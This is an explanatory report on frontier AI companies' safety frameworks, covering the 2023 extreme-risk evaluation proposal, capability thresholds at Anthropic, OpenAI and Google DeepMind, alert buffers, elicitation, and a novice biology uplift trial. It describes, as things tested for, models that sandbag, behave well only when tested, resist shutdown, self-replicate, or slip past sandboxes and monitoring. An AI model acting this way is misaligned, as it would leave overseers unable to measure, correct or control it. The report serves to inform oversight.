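# Model evaluation for extreme risks in frontier AI companies' training and deployment decisions

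## What an evaluation blueprint is and where it came from

An evaluation blueprint is an AI developer's plan for which tests for extreme risk it will run on a model, when it will run them, and which decisions will depend on the results. Those decisions are whether to continue training the model, whether to let the company's own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies have published policies that put such a plan into effect. Any such policy is a safety framework, whatever the company calls it.

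Developers need a plan because they cannot fully predict what their models will be able to do. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities while training on very large amounts of data. Developers steer this process imperfectly and discover much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Anthropic has compared this to a car industry in which each new car might have a dangerous ability, such as supersonic speed, that no engineer designed.

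Abilities can also grow fast. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In 2024, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. In 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers gave it network access and directed it to attack. A developer still relying on a single 2024 test by then would have been badly wrong about what its models could do.

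### What the tests look for

The blueprint comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a proposal published in May 2023 by 21 people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. They asked developers to add a new class of tests to the ones they already ran for properties such as bias and truthfulness. The new tests concern harm that is extreme in scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. Severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, also counts.

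Such harm could come from misuse, where a person uses the model for a harmful purpose, or from misalignment, where the model pursues goals that its developer and users did not intend. Shevlane and colleagues excluded harm from models that are merely bad at an important job, which existing tests can catch. They also excluded harm that depends mostly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals little about it.

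"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation examines whether a model could cause or enable extreme harm if it were misaligned or misused. An alignment evaluation examines whether the model tends to use its abilities in unintended ways, such as by seeking power or resisting shutdown.

The proposal lists nine dangerous capabilities. One is weapons acquisition. A model might give workable instructions for making a biological weapon, or contribute to discoveries that make new weapons possible. Another is situational awareness, which includes the ability to distinguish training, testing and real use. This ability complicates evaluation in general, because a model that has it could behave well only while being tested.

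Shevlane and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities needed to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would then require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended. The model need not have every ability itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply the missing ones.

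Alignment evaluation looked like the harder of the two tasks. For example, a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. Testers would have to cover a very wide range of situations, and preferably examine the model's internal workings as well.

Shevlane and colleagues considered the developer's own staff irreplaceable as testers because they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. They suggested a testing team that would be independent of the people building the model and report directly to the company's leaders. External researchers would also get access, probably through an online interface, to explore the model or check particular properties. Independent auditors would run tests to judge whether the company should train or release the model. Few such auditors existed in 2023. The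 best-known early case was ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. Before GPT-4 and Claude were released more widely, it had tested whether they could spread and sustain copies of themselves.

### The workflow, from small models to public use

Before training a new model, the developer tests weaker ones, both earlier products and small experimental models, to try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. The forecast goes into a training risk assessment, which helps the developer decide whether to begin the run. If the results are worrying, the developer can delay, study where the problem came from, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues say that a change of method should remove the cause of a bad result and not just improve the test score. They also concede that some abilities appear only at large scale, so tests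 on small models may not reveal them.

During training, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals, and the developer should pause the run if a result is worrying enough. Because a pause is expensive, the proposal advises companies to have other projects ready to use the idle computers and to avoid promising customers and investors a firm release date for a particular model.

Once the model is trained, a deployment risk assessment covers whether it is safe to release and which safeguards a release would need. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). After a bad result, the company can still release the model with restrictions. It can allow fewer users,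 withhold tools such as web browsing or code execution, limit how many steps the model may take unsupervised, or refuse to let customers train it further. But if a model is capable enough and badly aligned, even a narrow release could be too dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues also thought that internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, might need tests beforehand. For example, a coding assistant that can plant subtle flaws in software puts its own developer at risk first.

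The company releases the model gradually, starting with a small group of users and widening access as evidence accumulates from tests and actual use. Testing continues after release because users find applications and prompts that the company did not anticipate, and because the company keeps changing the model and the tools connected to it. Shevlane and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason in steps. Continuous review would let the company restrict or end a deployment at any time, and the findings would inform the risk assessment for the next training run.

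*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a summary for general readers, presents the same plan as a diagram with four phases: before training, during training, before deployment and after deployment. Several of the steps are decision gates, points at which work on a model may continue only if stated conditions hold.

The plan uses test results for transparency and security as well as for training and deployment decisions. For transparency, developers would warn one another and regulators about alarming results, submit their risk assessments to outside criticism before release, publish findings for other scientists, and show policymakers what a model can do through demonstrations. Today a company usually reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report, which periodically assesses the catastrophic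 risk from all its models in scope. For security, a developer that found a dangerous result would isolate the model, control its network access and require two people to authorise any change to the systems that run it. These precautions are meant to guard against insiders, outside attackers and the model itself.

### Inform or bind

Shevlane and colleagues write that risk assessments "inform (or bind)" important decisions, but they do not choose between the two. This matters because if results only inform decisions, a company's leaders can weigh a worrying report against a launch date and a rival's progress, and go ahead. If results bind, the company has said beforehand which result stops the work, and its leaders have to break or rewrite their own rule to continue.

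The proposal has little detail on what a binding rule would contain. "Sufficiently concerning" results should delay or pause training, but no number or description defines that threshold. The proposal mentions approval by an outside auditor or regulator only for "mature governance regimes". This is understandable for 2023, when most of the tests did not exist yet.

There is also an argument against tying decisions too tightly to test results. A rule that depends on a test inherits the test's blind spots, and Shevlane and colleagues list several: routes to harm that nobody has imagined, abilities that testers fail to bring out, and models that behave well because they are being tested. They also worried that companies would trust good results too much and release risky models, and that testing could itself do harm. These problems make a passed test weaker evidence than a failed one, but they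 do not favour leaving the decision to judgment after the fact, because the same blind spots would mislead the people judging.

### From proposal to company policy

Companies began to write binding rules within four months. Much of the design came from Paul Christiano, one of the 21 signatories of the 2023 proposal, and from ARC Evals, now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. The policy should also explain how the developer will test its models, what it will do if they reach the limit before the protections are ready, and how others can check that it is following the policy.

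METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought the worry was premature, because a company would halt only if tests showed danger. METR acknowledged that this depends on accurate tests. It also expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risk.

Anthropic was the first major company to adopt such a policy, on 19 September 2023. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) credited Christiano and ARC Evals. It set the threshold for catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model, which was lower than the threshold in the May proposal. From here on, this report uses "extreme risk" to mean risk of harm at about that level or above, although each company words its own definition.

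The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. These criteria are capability thresholds, meaning specified levels of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic measured the added risk of misuse against search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a race to the bottom. The alternative is to count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what comparable models already pose.

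Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, to avoid crossing a threshold unawares. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a buffer of about sixfold. If a dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of *C*, the tests trigger at *C*/6. In the worst case, a model falls just short of that point in one round and is next tested at four times as much, or about two thirds of *C*, where it triggers the tests while still below the danger level. With a buffer smaller than fourfold, a model could go from apparently safe to dangerous between two rounds. This kind of early warning level is called an alert threshold. The arithmetic holds only if the tests do trigger that early, which Anthropic could aim for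 but hardly confirm in advance.

It also holds only if the tests bring out what the model can do. Elicitation is the effort to bring this out through prompting, tools, computing power or further training. Anthropic committed to using techniques close to its best, and it counted a model as level 3 if extra work costing less than 1% of the training budget would get it there. If a test triggered before the protections were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The rule is binding, but Anthropic's board could change it, and when announcing the commitments, Anthropic (2023) called them its "current best guess".

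Governments took an interest at about the same time. The UK government encouraged companies to publish their policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI published its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December. It tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In each category, a model gets a score from "low" to "critical", once without safeguards and once with them. The score with safeguards represents residual risk. OpenAI would release a model only if that score was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or lower.

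OpenAI also specified who decides. A technical team gathers the evidence, a Safety Advisory Group reviews it, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The process leads to a determination, which is the company's formal conclusion on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The company's leaders may also decide without the advisory group, so the process binds the company only to the extent that its chief executive and board follow it.

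Google DeepMind published the third such policy on 17 May 2024. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the 2023 proposal, helped write the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which called the policy exploratory. The commitments are softer than Anthropic's. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (Google DeepMind, 2024) said the company was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, whereas OpenAI had promised a test for any increase above twofold. By the arithmetic above, a sixfold interval needs a buffer of more than six. If a model reached an alert threshold before the protections were ready, Google DeepMind would put work on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. For some deployments it wanted a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given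 use.

These first versions, which all three companies have since rewritten, followed the 2023 proposal much more fully on dangerous capabilities, which their thresholds describe, than on alignment. OpenAI asked for dependable evidence of alignment only at the "critical" level, and Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI as a topic for future versions.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed a pledge at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, commits them to assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if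 they could not keep its risk below the thresholds. But the pledge is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2023 proposal, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development.

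## How companies decide what counts as dangerous

A safety framework starts from threat models, which describe who could do what harm with an AI model, and by which steps. The company works out which of those steps people cannot manage today and what abilities a model would need to get them through. Those abilities define a capability threshold.

A small group with little training that wants to release a dangerous germ would have to obtain or design it, check that it works, prepare it in a form that spreads, and release it. Most such groups would fail at one of these steps for lack of expertise, so the threshold describes a model that could supply the missing expertise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the general method. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities"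 a model would need to cause it.

A path that nobody has foreseen therefore has no threshold. Companies also leave out some of the harms they do foresee.

### Which harms get a threshold

OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is version 2 of its policy, an area of ability becomes a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and regular tests, if the risk meets five criteria:

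- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools from around 2021.
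- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a workable way to undo it.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI studies five others, which it calls "Research Categories", without setting thresholds for them. These include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real conditions.

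Under the second criterion, a severe danger can go without a threshold because nobody has a good test for it yet. Self-replication and deception were central to the 2023 proposal, but OpenAI has not set thresholds for either, partly because it considers the threat models or the measurements immature.

OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but dropped it from the new version of its framework, which no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said persuasion does not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

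Five months later, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and notes that the harm would come more slowly than in other areas and that society could defend itself. Manipulation would fail OpenAI's fifth criterion for those reasons, but Google DeepMind keeps the threshold and treats them as grounds for lighter security measures.

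Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cybersecurity. The only two areas on all three lists are biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Each of OpenAI's tracked categories has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it then needs safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and it then needs safeguards while still in development.

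In biology, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help they would have lacked even with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement.

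OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI's threat model is that a shortage of skilled labour limits the number of attacks today. The company is also concerned that a High model that can work alone for long periods could get past its own sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all other risks.

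A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it produces working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has since concluded that its model Astra meets this threshold.

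The thresholds for AI self-improvement cover a less direct danger, that AI could speed up AI research enough for new abilities to arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is rated Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. An example of such progress would be going from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, in about four weeks.

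These definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI has promised to revise them. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it still judged Astra by the 2025 wording. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

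### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind has five main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one covers cyberattacks, one covers manipulation, and two cover AI research. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

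Google DeepMind defines danger by consequences, whereas OpenAI mostly describes tasks that testers can set a model directly, such as finding zero-day flaws without help. To apply its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how much more they would achieve, and how well defenders would cope. This definition is closer to what people fear, but tests of the model reveal less about whether it meets the threshold.

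The lower of the two AI research levels applies when Google DeepMind has used a model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. The higher level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

On 17 April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which Flynn and colleagues describe as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Of the two so far, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level if it can work out enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight so well that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. This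 threshold applies even if the company is unsure, whereas most of the others require it to conclude that the model has the ability.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a model from October, still uses both kinds of level.

### Why Anthropic moved away from AI Safety Levels

In Anthropic's first policy, each AI Safety Level referred to both a kind of model and the protections that kind of model required. The company later separated the two meanings in stages, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

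In October 2024, Anthropic redefined its levels to mean only sets of safeguards, and used separate capability thresholds to determine which set a model needed. A model that was dangerous in one respect could then get protections suited to that danger. Anthropic also decided that early signs of self-replication, which had been enough to put a model at level 3, did not justify level 3 protections and should instead prompt more testing. In March 2025, the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It had found that dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge in matching groups.

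Anthropic went further in a full rewrite in February 2026. It still uses the levels as names for protections it already has, but it no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

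Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and deceiving others. Such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Because this threshold depends on use as well as ability, the same model could fall below it as a public chatbot and above it as an agent helping to train its successor.

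The fourth threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to suit current models best. A model can reach the threshold in two ways.

One criterion is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company's policy defines "competitive" as "within a factor of 5", so a system that cost five times as much as the staff would still count.

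The other is that AI progress doubles in speed. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, which multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

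OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Progress in a fifth of the time is five times the normal rate, while Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate, although the companies measure from different starting points. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially accelerating".

### The same danger in three wordings

Biological and chemical weapons show how far apart the definitions can be even when the underlying worry is the same.

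| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| What they could then do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe |
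| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | A baseline without generative AI | No baseline stated |
| The other level | Higher: an expert develops a new threat, or the model completes the work alone | Lower: attacks with significant but not severe harm | Higher: a well-funded team develops new weapons without a scarce specialist |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions describe nearly the same novice, but OpenAI's covers only the steps up to creating the threat. A model that could guide someone through making a known toxin, but not through spreading it widely, might therefore be High at OpenAI, below the threshold at Anthropic, and only at the tracked level at Google DeepMind. Readers need to know which company's threshold is meant to interpret an announcement that a model has or has not crossed "the biological threshold".

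The assessment also depends on what a new model is compared with. If a company compared each new model with the best one already on the market, the added help might always look small, even as the total help available kept growing. A fixed baseline prevents this. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. It considers a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

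### Sounding the alarm early

Google DeepMind still sets an alert threshold below each critical level, and it calls the gap between them the safety buffer. The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, and again if a later version advances enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

An invented example shows how large the buffer has to be. Suppose that a model's measured ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six months. Between two tests, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The alarm must therefore sound at 1/2.8 of the danger level, which is about 35%. In general:

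alarm level = danger level × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

Here *t* is the time between tests and *d* is the time in which ability doubles.

If the danger level is 100, a model that scores 34 today doesn't set off the alarm, but it will score about 96 at the next test, so the company will catch it just before it reaches the danger level. If the company had set the alarm at 50, a model could score 49 without setting it off, then cross the danger level about four months later, almost two months before the next test.

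Even an alarm at 35% leaves almost no time to act. If the company needs three months to prepare its safeguards, it has to allow for nine months of growth and set the alarm at about 21%. If progress speeds up and ability doubles every three months, the original 35% alarm has to drop to 25%. Weak testing also lowers the figure. If testers bring out only 80% of what a model can do, an alarm meant for 35% has to go off at a measured 28%.

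Real thresholds are harder to handle, because nobody knows what half of the ability to help a novice build a weapon would look like, or how quickly that ability doubles. This problem affected the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy. The company later acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results.

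Google DeepMind avoids the problem by giving no number for its alert thresholds. The thresholds may draw on test results, expert judgment and other information, and the company can adjust them or test more often if progress is faster than the safety buffer allows for. It can also update a threshold after a model has reached it, provided that it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but the company makes that decision itself, and the published framework has no figure that outsiders could use to check it.

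### Words or test scores

All three companies' definitions of danger depend heavily on how they interpret words like "meaningful", "significantly" or "reasonably hardened". Each company interprets its own definitions and has a commercial reason to conclude that its model falls below the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also pointed out that the High threshold requires automation, even though AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work.

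Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic said much the same about an earlier version of its AI research threshold. It had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence.

When a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends heavily on how the threshold is interpreted, and Anthropic has twice chosen the interpretation under which its models would reach it later. The February 2026 policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. In July,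 it considered a case in which progress is steady or slowing but would be dramatically slower without AI. It decided that this would not count, because the trend might simply continue. Both decisions are defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, and Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A fixed test score would leave less room for this. The companies reply that scores go out of date, and they have good evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While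 taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. A threshold tied to the original ExploitBench would have needed replacing just when a model had become capable enough for it to matter.

In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning tests fixed in advance. Fixed tests could miss new dangers or flag a model as dangerous too early, and the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

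OpenAI's "fifth of the time" and Anthropic's doubling measure the pace of research itself, so no model can outgrow them as Astra outgrew ExploitBench. But such measures come late. OpenAI calls its own figure a lagging indicator, because the company can confirm it only after several months of extremely fast progress. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen, which gives earlier warning but again requires judgment.

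Because tests become outdated, a company has good reason not to keep the same score in its policy for years. This is a much weaker objection to announcing a score shortly before testing a particular model and replacing it for the next. The company could keep the threshold in words and state beforehand which results on its current tests it would accept as evidence that the model had crossed it. Anthropic says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about the deciding tests. That is a fair reason for leaving them out of a long-term policy, but a company about to test a finished model already knows which tests it will run.

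## How test results become a finding that a threshold is or is not reached

Before a company can judge whether a model has reached a threshold, it has to decide which version to test. The company saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, trains some of them further, and releases updates after launch. No company runs the full set of danger tests on every version, so each needs a rule for when to test again.

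### Which versions get tested

After a round of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, Google DeepMind uses a quick "material capability change assessment" to decide whether the new version needs another full assessment. Staff compare it with the last version that had one, looking at size, origin, the kinds of input each handles and scores on general benchmarks. The new version needs another full assessment only if it is clearly better and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

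This could miss a model version that improves at one dangerous skill, for example after extra training on biology, while its general scores barely change. Shortened danger tests at this stage might reveal the improvement, but the framework makes them optional. Google DeepMind may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

OpenAI considers the planned use as well as the model when deciding what to test. It tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if its existing safeguards report doesn't address the resulting risks. This covers every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even one that only OpenAI's staff will use. An old model can need new tests if OpenAI releases its weights or lets customers train it further. Small updates and distilled models (models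 trained to imitate a larger one) need testing only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly, so someone has to notice the growth before OpenAI runs the tests that would measure it properly.

Anthropic at first decided when to test its models partly by elapsed time, with a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Anthropic also decides whether some models reach a threshold by comparing them with other models. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves a lot of work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it could also be wrong about Sonnet 5 as a result.

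### From automated tests to a written finding

OpenAI describes the steps from test to finding in the most detail. It begins with Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that it can run cheaply on every covered model. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. In biology, the tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. They also check whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online.

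Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve a laboratory study, tests by an outside organisation, or specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model.

The group gives high scores more scrutiny than low ones. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend nothing further. If the model scores above them, the group can still find that the model has not crossed the real threshold, because the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This approach is sensible if the automated tests are much easier than causing the real harm, but if they are badly designed, the group may end its inquiry after a low score,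 before an expert has looked at the model. OpenAI has not promised to publish its indicative thresholds before testing, so outsiders may be unable to compare them with the group's judgment.

### A trial with 153 novices

The thresholds for biological weapons concern what a person could do with a model's answers, while automated tests measure only the answers. One way to find out what people could do is to put them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to learn the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence.

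The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

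The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

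The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no meaningful help. So few people in either group finished that, on the main measure, the data are consistent with the group using the models succeeding at anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

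Human trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, after companies had released stronger models. A company could hardly repeat it before every launch.

Even so, the study revealed a weakness in the models that automated tests had missed. Models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, but in the DNA task they often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In 2025, high benchmark scores overstated how much models would help novices in practice.

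### Getting the model's best performance

The novices also had trouble getting good answers from the models, which is an elicitation problem. Professional testers can have the same problem, and then a low score reflects the tester's effort more than the model's ability.

OpenAI tries to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get from the model. It uses the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and let it work through many steps. It also tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal would count as a failure. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may find a better technique after release.

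Simple techniques such as best-of-N, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best, can greatly increase a model's measured success rate. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one of the ten to succeed. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out best-of-N or had not asked the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low, and began to track such gaps.

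Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its own tests, so it wants those tests to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research with Google's models. It may therefore also count its own record of progress as evidence. Months of real use probably draw out a model's abilities better than any test, but that evidence comes too late to inform the decision whether to let staff use the model.

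### Why failures prove less than successes

A single success shows testers that a model can complete a dangerous task, but they can't rule out that ability even after 50 failures.

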